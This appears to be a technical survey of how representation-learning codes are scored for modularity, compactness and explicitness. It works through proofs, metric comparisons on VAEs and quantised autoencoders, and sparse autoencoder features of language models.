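Suppose a code is compact and explicit but not modular. Some latent z then depends on two factors. In the simplest case, these are two bits, a and b. Because the code is compact, a and b affect no other latent. If only a and b vary, every latent except z stays constant, so any weighted sum of the latents is a multiple of z plus a constant. The linear rules for a and b are therefore both thresholds on z.

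Two thresholds cut a line into at most three pieces. All values of z within one piece give the same pair of answers, so the two rules can produce at most three different pairs. But a and b have four combinations, so the rules must get at least one wrong, and the code is not explicit.

More values make the problem worse. If a has k values and b has m, even a multiclass linear rule has to give each value a single interval of z. The k + m − 2 cuts between intervals divide z into k + m − 1 pieces, but there are km combinations. Four colours and six sizes, for example, give 9 pieces for 24 combinations. Two numerical factors can't share a latent either, because if both were linear functions of z, each would determine the other and they couldn't vary independently.

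Linear regression gives a version of the result for imperfect codes. If a compact, noise-free code encodes n independent numerical factors in one latent, the latent's squared correlations with them add up to at most 1, so the factors' average R² is at most 1/n. If the latent is 2a + b, the R² is 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, so the average is 0.5, the maximum for two factors.

The proof needs three assumptions. First, every combination of the two factors must occur. If a can be 1 only when b is 1, only three combinations occur, and the latent a + b has a different value for each. A threshold at 0.5 recovers b and one at 1.5 recovers a, so this code is compact and explicit without being modular. Real factors are often related this way. For instance, a photograph can show a person's smile only if it shows their face.

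Second, compactness has to mean that a factor affects only one latent, not just that one latent is enough to recover the factor. In (a + 0.1b, b), a threshold on the first latent recovers a and a threshold on the second recovers b, although the first latent mixes the two factors. Under the weaker meaning, this code would also fill the empty row. Finally, the rule must be linear, because a two-level decision tree can read both bits from 2a + b.

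Ridgeway and Mozer illustrated the criteria with sixteen sample codes, each shown as a scatter plot on two latents. Eight are noise-free, and the other eight are noisy versions of them. Half the codes have two binary factors, and the rest have a single factor with four values, which makes them automatically modular. If a code counts as explicit only when it is explicit for every factor, the eight noise-free codes cover the same seven combinations as the table above, with "modular and explicit" appearing twice. The code closest to the missing combination is compact but explicit for only one of its two factors, like 2a + b. In their table, none of the noisy codes is explicit, but each has the same modularity and compactness as its noise-free version.

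### Counting latents and factors

A code that is both modular and compact must also have at least as many latents as factors. If we tick every cell of the relation matrix where the latent depends on the factor, a modular code has at most one tick per latent and a compact code has exactly one per factor, so each factor needs its own latent.

Suppose there are n latents and n factors, every factor has at least one tick, and the code is perfectly modular. Modularity allows at most one tick per latent, or n in total, so each factor has exactly one and the code is also perfectly compact. Carbonneau and colleagues state this result without a formal proof.

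The requirement that every factor be represented is essential. For the factors a and b, the code (a, a) has as many latents as factors and is perfectly modular, but it stores a twice and omits b.

Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a compact code need not be modular, because one latent can hold two factors while another holds none. The code (2a + b, 0) is an example. But a compact code is modular if no latent is inactive. Compactness puts each of the n factors in exactly one latent, so if each of the n latents holds at least one factor, each holds exactly one.

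Suppose there are more latents than factors and every latent carries information about a measured factor. If the code is perfectly modular, each latent carries information about only one factor, so at least two latents must share a factor. Perfect compactness allows only one latent per factor, so the code can't have both. Hsu and colleagues state this for codes from which the evaluator has removed the inactive latents, and say that modularity should take priority.

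A code with more latents than factors can still be perfect on both properties if the extra latents are inactive. For example, (a, b, 0, 0) has twice as many latents as factors and is perfect on both. Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, say that their models cannot be perfect on both because they have twice as many latents as factors. Their conclusion holds only if the models use more latents for the measured factors than there are factors.

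Hsu and colleagues' own filter leaves a smaller gap, because it would keep the lighting latent from the earlier example. The code (a, b, lighting) has three varying latents for two measured factors but is still perfectly modular and compact with respect to those two. The proof depends on whether a latent carries information about the measured factors, not on whether it varies.

The result rules out perfect scores, but not high ones. Suppose two factors each have their own latent, and a third latent carries 1% of the information about the first factor and none about the second. InfoM is then 1 and InfoC is 0.99. Exact copies reduce compactness much more. With seven factors and two copies of each, InfoC is 0.46 and completeness is 0.74, while modularity is still perfect.

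Raw pixels are an extreme case, with thousands of latents for a handful of factors. On the robot-arm photographs, Eastwood and colleagues measured a disentanglement of 0.84 and a completeness of 0.41 for the pixels using a random forest as the probe, possibly because many pixels help to predict mainly one factor, such as the background colour, while each factor affects many pixels. With a neural network as the probe, both scores were much lower, at 0.22 and 0.16, so the gap between them depends on the probe as well as on the number of latents.

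Developers seldom aim for equal numbers of latents and factors. Carbonneau and colleagues advise using more latents than measured factors, to leave room for composite factors and unmeasured ones.

### Four orientations on a line, a square and a tetrahedron

Compactness can also conflict with explicitness. The strict test of explicitness requires a linear rule that separates each value of a factor from the rest. No compact code passes this test for a factor with three or more values, because at least one value lies between two others on the factor's single latent. The first row of the table at the start of this section works only because its factors are bits.

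If an object can point in four directions (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°), a yes-or-no question about its direction splits them into two groups, and there are seven possible splits. Four separate one direction from the other three. Two separate neighbouring pairs, such as 0° and 90° from 180° and 270°. The last separates the opposite pairs, 0° and 180° from 90° and 270°, so the answer gives the axis the object lies along.

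A single latent that stores the angle puts the four directions on a line. A linear rule is then a threshold in one of the three gaps between them, so it can make only three of the seven splits. Two latents that store the cosine and sine put the directions at the corners of a square. A straight line can separate any one corner or any two neighbouring corners from the rest, but it can't separate one diagonal pair from the other, which is the exclusive-or problem again. A third latent, cos 2θ, is 1 for one diagonal pair and −1 for the other. Adding it turns the square into a tetrahedron, whose corners a plane can split in every possible way.

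| | Latents | One direction against three | Neighbouring pairs | Opposite pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 3 of 7 |
| Square | 2 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 6 of 7 |
| Tetrahedron | 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 7 of 7 |

All three codes contain the same 2 bits about the direction, and all are modular because every latent depends only on direction. The more questions linear rules can answer from one of these codes, the less compact the code is.

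The gap widens with more directions. Eight directions can be split into two groups in 127 ways. A linear rule can make 7 of these splits when the directions lie on a line and 28 when they lie on a circle. Making all 127 requires seven latents.

The best number of latents depends on which questions people will ask. Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness score covers only the splits that separate one value from the rest, so the square and the tetrahedron would both get the maximum score. Someone who needs to know which axis the object lies along would want the third latent. Someone reading the code by eye may prefer the single angle, since a person can answer all seven questions from it without a linear rule.

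### Adding noise and mixing factors

Carbonneau and colleagues ran two controlled tests that lower the criteria selectively. In the noise test, described earlier for the scores it gives to pure noise, each of eight latents is

z = (1 − α)v + αn,

where v is the latent's own factor, n is random noise and α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Factors and noise are both uniform between 0 and 1. They drew 20,000 samples and averaged the results over 100 repetitions.

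Until α reaches 1, each latent depends on only one factor and each factor affects only one latent, so the code remains perfectly modular and compact. Explicitness falls as α rises. The formula gives a linear rule R² values of 1, 0.94, 0.69, 0.31, 0.06 and 0.

Most explicitness scores fell with the noise, as they should. DCI's modularity and compactness scores were robust to it, although Carbonneau and colleagues warn that chance differences between weights can make them look more robust than they are. The information-based scores fell even though the structure had not changed, because noise moves latent values into neighbouring bins, which lowers the estimated mutual information.

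Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that modularity and compactness require some explicitness, but that one cannot infer how explicit a code is from high values of the other two. The second claim follows from the experiment. The first is reasonable if explicitness means that the information is present in some form, but it is false for linear explicitness. Suppose a factor takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability, and a single latent encodes them as 1, 3, 0 and 2. The code is modular and compact and preserves all the information about the factor, but the latent has zero correlation with the factor, so a linear regression has an R² of 0.

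In the mixing test, each latent combines two neighbouring factors with weights 1 − α and α. At α = 0, the code copies the factors exactly. As α rises towards 0.5, modularity and compactness both decline, but explicitness scores stay high because a linear rule can still undo the mixing.

Carbonneau and colleagues say that the factors remain completely recoverable, but this isn't true at exactly α = 0.5 if the number of factors is even, as it was in the noise test. In that case, adding 0.1 to every odd-numbered factor and subtracting 0.1 from every even-numbered one leaves all the latents unchanged, so the latents don't determine the factors. With eight factors, a linear rule then explains only seven eighths of each factor's variance. At any lower α, the mixing is fully reversible.

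The test could not have lowered only modularity. The impossibility proof above shows that when the factors vary independently, a code that loses modularity but stays perfectly explicit must also lose compactness.

Only some of the metrics detected the mixing. The early metric that Ridgeway and Mozer class as a measure of modularity still gave a perfect score at α = 0.5. It holds one factor fixed and uses a classifier to identify that factor from which latents vary less than usual. In the mixed code, fixing each factor reduces the variation in a different pair of latents, so the classifier can still identify the factor even though every latent is a blend.

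Eastwood and colleagues tested a more thorough mixture as part of DCI-ES. They took MPI3D, a dataset of robot-arm photographs, and replaced its seven factors with seven weighted sums of all the factors. The weights in each sum were nearly equal, with small random differences to keep the mixture reversible. They compared the mixture with a noisy copy of the factors, using neural networks of increasing size as probes.

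| | Disentanglement (D) | Completeness (C) | Informativeness (I) | Explicitness (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Linear mixture | 0.13 | 0.22 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The linear mixture is the clearest evidence that explicitness doesn't imply modularity. A linear probe recovers every factor, but almost no latent is specific to one factor. In theory, D and C should both be 0. The measured values may be higher because the importances come from the probe, and the weights it uses to undo a nearly even mixture can be quite uneven. On a second dataset, of rendered cars, D was 0.21 and C was 0.22, again with perfect I and E.

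The noisy copy has nearly the opposite profile, with high D and C but imperfect informativeness.

### What perfect scores prove about the true factors

A theory of identifiability states when a method recovers the true factors and what ambiguity remains. For example, the order of the factors is usually left open, because no method can determine whether the first latent should be colour or size. Eastwood and colleagues prove what perfect DCI-ES scores imply about identifiability. They assume that there are as many latents as factors, and standardise them all to mean 0 and variance 1.

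The proof starts from the matrix of importances, in which every factor's column adds up to 1. If D = 1, no latent matters for more than one factor, and if C = 1, no factor relies on more than one latent. With equal numbers of latents and factors, each row and column must then contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros, so the matrix is a permutation matrix. Eastwood and colleagues assume both D = 1 and C = 1, but D = 1 is enough here. Every factor has at least one latent because its column adds up to 1, and no two factors can share a latent, so each factor has exactly one.

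The permutation shows which latents the probe uses but not whether it predicts well, since even a useless probe has importances that add up to 1, so the proof also requires I = 1. If the probe is linear and predicts perfectly, each factor equals a weighted sum of the latents, and the permutation leaves only one latent in each sum. The factor and that latent both have variance 1, so its weight is 1 or −1, and the code matches the list of factors except for order and signs.

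With a nonlinear probe, the scores show only that each factor is some function of one latent. If the probe as a whole is invertible and differentiable, each latent is also an invertible function of one factor. The code might still contain the cube of the brightness, for instance, rather than the brightness itself, and the evaluator couldn't tell from these scores.

Explicitness distinguishes the two cases if the weakest probe on the curve is linear. The examples below use two numerical factors, width w and brightness v, before standardising.

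| Perfect scores | What remains unknown | Example of a code |
|---|---|---|
| D, C, I and E | order and signs | (−v, w) |
| D, C and I | order, and an invertible function for each factor | (v³, w³) |
| I and E | an invertible linear map | (w + v, w − v) |

*Who Guards the Guardians?* describes these three levels as standard in identifiability theory. The last row again requires equal numbers of latents and factors. With extra latents, a linear rule may recover all the factors even though some latents are nonlinear mixtures of them. The three-latent code in the previous section, which added a product to an exclusive-or, is an example.

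The nonlinear result also requires a latent's importance to be zero exactly when the probe doesn't use that latent. Many importance measures fail this condition. Eastwood and colleagues mention measures based on average performance, which can give zero importance to a latent the probe uses if that latent sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. They warn that SAGE, the measure they use for neural networks, may not meet the condition. The importances of a random forest do meet it, but a forest isn't invertible, so the theorem doesn't cover the version of DCI that Carbonneau and colleagues recommend, which uses random forests. Eastwood and colleagues still consider forests a principled option, especially because many factors are categorical.

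However, recovering the factors doesn't always produce perfect scores. In simulations where one factor was a function of another, *Who Guards the Guardians?* found that D fell below 1 even for a code that only rescaled each factor. The probe could use either of two latents to predict the dependent factor, so it divided the importance between them. More samples did not eliminate the drop in D, but it shrank as the number of factors rose from 5 to 20.

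The theorems cover only perfect scores, and a high score can be misleading when there are more latents than factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* also built codes in which the latents were linear mixtures of five independent factors. D rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many latents as factors to about 0.80 with ten times as many. The latents were still mixtures, so the higher score did not mean that the code was any closer to recovering the individual factors.

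## How the criteria trade off in trained models

Only a few trade-offs between the criteria are logically necessary. For example, a code with more active latents than factors can't be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact. Most reported trade-offs come from a training objective that improves one criterion but worsens another. A trade-off isn't logically necessary if another trained model scores higher on both criteria.

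### What β does to modularity and explicitness

The best-known case is the β-VAE. For each image, its encoder outputs a bell curve for every latent, and its decoder reconstructs the image from random draws from those curves. Training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + β × KL.

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the encoder's curves are from a standard bell curve that is the same for every image. It is zero if the encoder ignores the image, and it grows as the latents carry more information. A larger β penalizes that information more heavily. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE).

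In 2018, Ridgeway and Mozer trained β-VAEs on Sprites, a set of images of video-game characters. The characters vary in seven factors, such as hair, armour and weapon, each with two to five values. As β rose, modularity improved but explicitness worsened. They called this trade-off "troubling" and said nobody had reported it before.

The paper's own method, the F-statistic loss, beat every β-VAE on both scores. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because its method learned from groups of images that matched on some factor and the β-VAE didn't. Still, a single code that does better on both scores is enough to show that the trade-off comes from the β-VAE and that the criteria don't logically require it.

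Ridgeway and Mozer don't explain why explicitness fell. The likely reason is that a higher price on information makes the model discard detail about the factors. A simplified model shows how. Suppose each factor is Gaussian and changes the pixels linearly, in its own independent direction. Let λ be the pixel variance that a factor causes, in units of the noise variance that the decoder assumes. Minimising the loss then gives a code from which a linear rule recovers the factor with

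R² = 1 − β/λ,

or 0 if β is larger than λ. The table applies this to a factor with a large effect on the pixels and one with a small effect.

| β | Strong factor (λ = 20) | Weak factor (λ = 3) | Average R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

The weak factor disappears first, even if it's the one people care about, such as a character's weapon, which may cover only a few pixels.

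The same model suggests why modularity improves. The encoder adds noise to each latent separately, and the strong factor is worth storing more precisely than the weak one. The code can give the two factors different amounts of noise only if they are in different latents. In this example, rotating the best code by 45° raises the loss by about 0.4β, as long as the code still stores both factors, so a higher β penalises mixing more heavily. If both factors affected the pixels equally, rotation would not change the loss and training would not favour separating them.

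Modularity can also rise because a code loses information. If a latent mixes a strong factor with a weak one, losing the weak one leaves it encoding a single factor. The Modularity score can be high even when a code contains almost no information about any factor.

In *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wanted to recognise radio transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware. One of their datasets, POWDER, has three factors: recording day (two values), signal standard (three) and transmitter (four). They compared their method with five kinds of VAE.

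| POWDER dataset | Modularity score | Explicitness score |
|---|---|---|
| Five VAEs | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 0.07 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Every VAE scored higher than the new method on modularity. But a linear classifier using the VAE codes identified the transmitter only about 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing among four. Four of the five VAEs had identical accuracies on all three factors, as if the classifier gave the same answer for every signal. The new method's near-perfect explicitness is less impressive because it was trained on the factor labels. On a second dataset, where the VAEs did capture some of the factors, the new method scored higher on both modularity and explicitness.

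### More separation at similar explicitness

In 2022, Eastwood and colleagues compared a VAE with a β-VAE, each with ten latents, and found no clear drop in explicitness. The table gives the models' scores with neural-network probes.

| | D | C | Informativeness | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, VAE | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Robot arm, β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Cars, VAE | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
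| Cars, β-VAE | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.78 |

The β-VAE is more modular and more compact on both datasets, while explicitness (E) barely changes. Eastwood and colleagues conclude that separating the factors and making them easy to read are "orthogonal and complementary" aims. A comparison of two models is weak evidence that the aims are orthogonal, but the table shows that modularity can rise a lot while E stays about the same.

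This doesn't contradict Ridgeway and Mozer, because missing information lowers their explicitness score but not E. A loss of information would show up in the table's informativeness scores, which are slightly lower for the β-VAE on both datasets.

The drop in informativeness also depends on the probe. With random Fourier features, the β-VAE lost 0.05 on each dataset, but with random forests it gained 0.01 on the robot arm and 0.04 on the cars. A forest splits the data on one latent at a time, so it probably benefits when factors line up with single latents, and this can make up for some lost detail.

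### Quantised latents

In 2023, Hsu and colleagues tried to separate factors by allowing each latent only ten values, as in QLAE. They reasoned that this limit would push the model to give each value a consistent meaning. They also used unusually strong weight decay, which penalises large network weights and so favours simple solutions.

They tested it on four image datasets: the fairly simple Shapes3D and the harder MPI3D, Falcor3D and Isaac3D. For each model and dataset, they tuned one setting, then trained the best version with five more random seeds. They required all the autoencoders to reconstruct the images almost perfectly, so none could gain modularity by discarding much of the image. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

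| | InfoM | InfoE | InfoC | D | I | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

QLAE improves on the plain autoencoder in all six columns, so the added constraints did not improve one criterion at the expense of another. Weight decay mostly affects modularity. Without it, modularity (InfoM) falls from 0.76 to 0.63, while explicitness (InfoE) falls only to 0.81 and compactness (InfoC) only to 0.48.

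Comparing QLAE with the β-TCVAE shows a trade-off between modularity and compactness. On Shapes3D, QLAE scored 0.95 on InfoM and 0.55 on InfoC, while the β-TCVAE scored 0.61 and 0.62. Hsu and colleagues say that QLAE's near-perfect modularity "induces" this trade-off. QLAE had twice as many latents as factors, but a code with spare latents can still score close to 1 on both measures, as the previous section explained. Most of the gap between QLAE's InfoC of 0.55 and 1 is due to training rather than a logical conflict between the criteria, except where a factor has more values than one latent can hold.

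Hsu and colleagues admit they don't fully understand why their method works so well. They also worry that it may suit the benchmarks too closely, because the datasets' factors and the model's latents are both discrete.

### Does penalising total correlation favour compactness?

To explain why the older models do well on InfoC, Hsu and colleagues point to total correlation, which measures how much the latents depend on one another:

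TC = H(z1) + H(z2) + … − H(z1, z2, …).

Both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, which is zero if the latents are independent. Hsu and colleagues argue that this penalty "essentially optimizes for compactness", so a compactness metric should rank both models above QLAE.

The small codes in the table below show that the argument is half right. Here a and b are again independent bits, and the angle takes eight evenly spaced values starting at 22.5°.

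| Code | Total correlation | Compact? |
|---|---|---|
| (a, b) | 0 bits | yes |
| (2a + b, 0) | 0 bits | yes |
| (a, a, b) | 1 bit | no |
| (cos θ, sin θ) | 1 bit | no |
| (a xor b, b) | 0 bits | no |

If the factors are independent, every compact code has zero total correlation, because each factor affects only one latent and the latents are therefore independent. The penalty discourages copies and storing an angle as a cosine and a sine. But zero total correlation doesn't guarantee compactness. The last row and a rotated pair of equally strong Gaussian factors both have zero total correlation without being compact. The (2a + b, 0) row shows that the penalty doesn't guarantee modularity either.

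The trained models give mixed evidence. Each cell below gives InfoC first and DCI's completeness second.

| | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.51 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.28 | 0.51 / 0.19 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 / 0.38 | 0.57 / 0.21 | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.46 / 0.16 |
| QLAE | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.38 | 0.49 / 0.54 |

Two older models can each be compared with QLAE on four datasets, for eight comparisons in total. The older model scores higher on InfoC in five, ties in one and scores lower in two, but it scores lower on completeness in all eight. The older models' advantage on InfoC also depends heavily on Falcor3D. Without that dataset, the β-VAE would average 0.50 on InfoC and QLAE 0.52.

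The explanation also implies that, of the two older models, the β-TCVAE should be at least as compact as the β-VAE. Raising β in the β-VAE penalises total correlation along with other things, including the total amount of information in the code, whereas the β-TCVAE was designed to put the extra pressure on total correlation alone. The β-TCVAE is more compact on three of the four datasets by InfoC but on only one by completeness.

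Hsu and colleagues note that completeness doesn't show the ranking they expected, but they don't explain why. VAE latents may be noisy enough that a random forest predicts slightly better by using several of them, which would lower completeness even if one latent held most of the information. Nobody appears to have tested this on these models. Until someone does, Hsu and colleagues' explanation of the ranking is plausible for InfoC but unsupported by DCI.

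A more direct test would add a total correlation penalty to a quantised model and change nothing else. Baykal and colleagues combined the penalty with quantisation in 2024, and report better DCI and InfoMEC scores than earlier methods. However, their model also shares one set of values across all latents, because ten values might be too few for orientation and too many for shape. When Hsu and colleagues shared values across latents in QLAE, average InfoM fell from 0.76 to 0.68.

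### Which criterion predicts usefulness?

In the largest early study of this question, *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues trained 360 VAEs of several types on two sets of simple images. They then trained ten reasoning networks on each VAE's code, 3,600 in total, to solve visual puzzles.

Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing, and the network chooses among six answers. One, two or three factors stay constant along each row. For example, all the objects in the first row might be red, and all those in the second row blue. The network has to work out which factors stay constant and find the answer that fits.

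Two older metrics, one by Higgins and colleagues and the other by Kim and Mnih, best predicted accuracy during the first 20,000 training steps. DCI's disentanglement score was slightly less predictive, and MIG and SAP were much weaker. Van Steenkiste and colleagues conclude that the best predictors mostly measure modularity, while the weak ones mostly measure compactness. This makes sense because the task depends on noticing which factors two images share.

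The advantage was mainly faster learning. After 100,000 steps, none of the disentanglement scores correlated strongly with accuracy, and the VAE's reconstruction error predicted it better. With enough examples, a network can learn to separate the factors in a mixed code, but it can't recover information that the code lacks.

Earlier work had found that single factors were easier to classify from disentangled codes. Van Steenkiste and colleagues suggest that explicitness might explain this, because several disentanglement metrics, such as DCI, SAP and MIG, partly measure it. Codes with high scores might then be useful because their factors are easy to read, not because the factors are separate.

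Their results give some evidence against explicitness being the whole cause. The two metrics that best predicted puzzle accuracy only require identifying which factor the evaluator held fixed, not recovering its value. If explicitness were the whole cause, DCI, SAP and MIG should have predicted accuracy better than these two. But puzzle accuracy also correlated with how accurately a logistic regression could read single factors, which is close to a direct test of explicitness. Settling the question would require comparing codes that differ in modularity but are equally explicit.

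A cleaner measure of modularity would also help, since Higgins and colleagues' metric failed the mixing test described earlier. DCI's score is less prone to this failure and was almost as predictive.

Eastwood and colleagues reached a different answer in 2022. They trained plain autoencoders, VAEs and β-VAEs on the robot-arm photographs, with 10 or 50 latents and five random seeds per setting, for 30 codes in total. They built 14 tasks from the seven known factors. In seven tasks, simple probes predicted a random weighted sum of the factors, and in the other seven they predicted whether one factor was above its median. For each code, they averaged the probes' performance over all the tasks.

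With linear probes, E had a correlation of 0.96 with performance. The table gives rank correlations, which depend only on how the codes rank.

| | D | C | Informativeness | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Shallow random forests | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Modularity and compactness hardly matter for linear probes, because a weighted sum can undo linear mixing, but they matter about as much as explicitness for shallow forests. The most useful criterion therefore depends on which kind of model will use the code.

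The correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence about usefulness than it seems. A linear probe that can predict every factor can also predict any weighted sum of them, so the half of the tasks that are weighted sums nearly repeat the measurement of explicitness. Most of the other tasks only add a threshold to one factor, so they are close to that measurement too. Code size may also contribute to the correlation, because linear probes tend to do better on larger codes, and these codes came in two sizes.

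A code can score perfectly on modularity, compactness and explicitness and still be hard to use for a task that depends on the same factors. If the factors are two bits, a and b, the code (a, b) has perfect scores, but a linear probe does no better than chance at predicting whether exactly one bit is 1, because the answer is the exclusive-or of the bits. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often assume that codes from which the factors are easy to read are also easy to use for other tasks. They suggest measuring a loss-capacity curve for the task itself.

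### Choosing a model by its score

Developers often use a disentanglement score to choose between versions of a model. In 2022, Carbonneau and colleagues tested whether different metrics lead to different choices. On each of two datasets, one of cars and one of toys, they trained 36 versions of a β-VAE, combining six values of β, from 0.001 to 100, with six code sizes, from 2 to 64 latents. They then ranked the versions by each metric.

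The metrics' rankings were compared in pairs using Kendall's coefficient, which is the share of model pairs that two metrics order the same way minus the share they order differently. With 36 models there are 630 pairs, so a coefficient of 0.2 would mean that two metrics order 378 pairs the same way and 252 differently.

Some metrics agreed, but many correlations between metrics were weak and some were negative. Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that two people using different metrics would have chosen different models, even if the metrics were meant to measure the same property. Randomness in training can't explain the disagreement, since every metric scored the same 36 codes. The correlations had broadly similar directions on both datasets, but their strength varied.

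The β trade-off could explain some of the negative correlations. If raising β improves modularity and lowers explicitness, metrics for the two properties will tend to rank models in opposite orders. The trade-off can't explain why metrics for the same property disagree, as InfoC and completeness do when ranking Hsu and colleagues' models. Those disagreements must come from how the metrics work.

### Robots and microscopes

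*GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports modularity, MIG and DCI for a latent action model. Such a model encodes what changed between two video frames, and the code can help train a robot. GDLAM's code has four groups of 32 latents, and the paper scores it against seven factors, six for the motion of the robot's hand and one for its gripper.

| | Modularity score | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
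| Best earlier model | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Yang and colleagues' model | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

The modularity scores aren't comparable, because each is computed over whole groups of latents. The new model has four groups, but Yang and colleagues treated the entire code of each earlier model as one group. Scored this way, even the perfectly modular code (a, b) would get 0, since its single group carries both factors equally.

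A score of 0.86 also doesn't mean that each group holds only one factor, because four groups can't hold seven factors without sharing. If three groups held two factors each and the fourth held one, with equal information about each factor, the score would be 0.875.

The ablations by Yang and colleagues compare versions of the same model, so they are better evidence about trade-offs. Each of the six ablations changed or removed one part of the design. Every change lowered DCI, from 0.88 to between 0.57 and 0.72, and slightly lowered the estimated information about the robot's action, from 1.22 bits to between 1.10 and 1.18. Better separation therefore came with more information, unlike in the β-VAE. One likely reason is that β is 0.001 or less in this model, so the training loss barely penalizes information. Other terms in the loss push the groups apart, such as a penalty on groups whose codes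 point in similar directions.

Yang and colleagues also report that robots trained with their code succeeded on 66.7% of attempts in one set of simulated tasks, 9.4 percentage points more than with the best earlier model. The two models differ in many ways besides modularity, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from separating the factors.

Dapueto and colleagues, studying plankton, yeast and human cells, use DCI for modularity, MIG for compactness and classification accuracy for explicitness. However, their classifiers predict the type of cell or organism, not the factors, and are boosted trees and small neural networks instead of linear rules. Their accuracy is therefore better described as a measure of usefulness than of explicitness.

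By that measure, adapting the model to the microscope images helped on all four datasets. The table shows accuracy with the small neural network.

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Plankton, lensless microscope | 77% | 95% |
| Plankton, WHOI15 | 52% | 63% |
| Yeast | 85% | 90% |
| Human cells | 63% | 73% |

The microscope images have no factor labels, but for the lensless plankton images Dapueto and colleagues compared some latents with properties they could calculate directly. The scale latent correlated at −0.91 with the organism's area, and the colour latent at −0.72 with its average redness. The match was weaker for shape. At least two latents therefore still tracked their factors on real images, but these correlations do not show whether they also respond to other factors.

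## Testing the criteria on features of language models

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, its activations. Most of these numbers respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the list into a much longer one whose entries, called features, are nearly all zero. Its encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature and replaces negative results with zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activations by multiplying each feature's value by a fixed direction for that feature and adding the results. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

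Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. "Monosemanticity" means a feature has a single meaning, which is close to modularity. The vector of features is the code, each feature is a latent, and the concepts an evaluator labels in the text are the factors.

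### Far more features than labelled concepts

Nobody can list every concept in ordinary text, so an evaluator labels a few and scores the features against those. Most features then match no labelled concept. Some are dead, like the roughly 65% of features in the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, which were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Many others follow something the evaluator did not label, like the lighting latent in the earlier example. DCI gives little weight to either kind.

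The counting results from the section on combinations apply only to features that carry information about a labelled concept. An SAE with thousands of features could therefore be perfectly modular and compact for four concepts if exactly four features carried any information about them.

A short list of concepts makes modularity easy to overestimate. A feature that responds to both the past tense and bridges looks modular if the evaluator labelled tense but not bridges. Concepts missing from the code itself don't lower the scores either. *Who Guards the Guardians?* proves that if a code copies some independent factors exactly and drops the rest, D and C both approach 1 as the sample grows. Only informativeness falls.

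Unused features also inflate completeness. With 10,000 features, a concept spread evenly over ten of them still scores 0.75, and one spread evenly over 100 scores 0.5.

### Pure features, scattered concepts

*From Isolation to Entanglement* applies the DCI-ES scores to SAEs. The researchers wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They generated 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. In some training sets they made two concepts correlate, for instance by making science sentences mostly positive, but they kept the concepts uncorrelated in the test sentences.

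They fed the sentences to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained four kinds of SAE on the activations. The ReLU kind is the basic design described above. Top-K keeps only the largest entries (here 128) and sets the rest to zero. SpADE makes weaker assumptions about the shapes that concepts form among the activations. The sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the difference in activations between two sentences. For comparison, they scored the raw activations, public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and linear probes trained on the labels.

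They computed disentanglement (D) and completeness (C) from the feature importances of classifiers trained to predict each concept, and explicitness from the loss-capacity curve. They measured informativeness with linear probes, so it overlaps with explicitness more than in the original framework.

All four kinds of SAE scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low on completeness. The raw activations did not score high on the first three. The paper shows the scores only as curves, so this comparison is qualitative. The SAE scores suggest that most of the relevant features each follow one concept, but that each concept is spread over many features.

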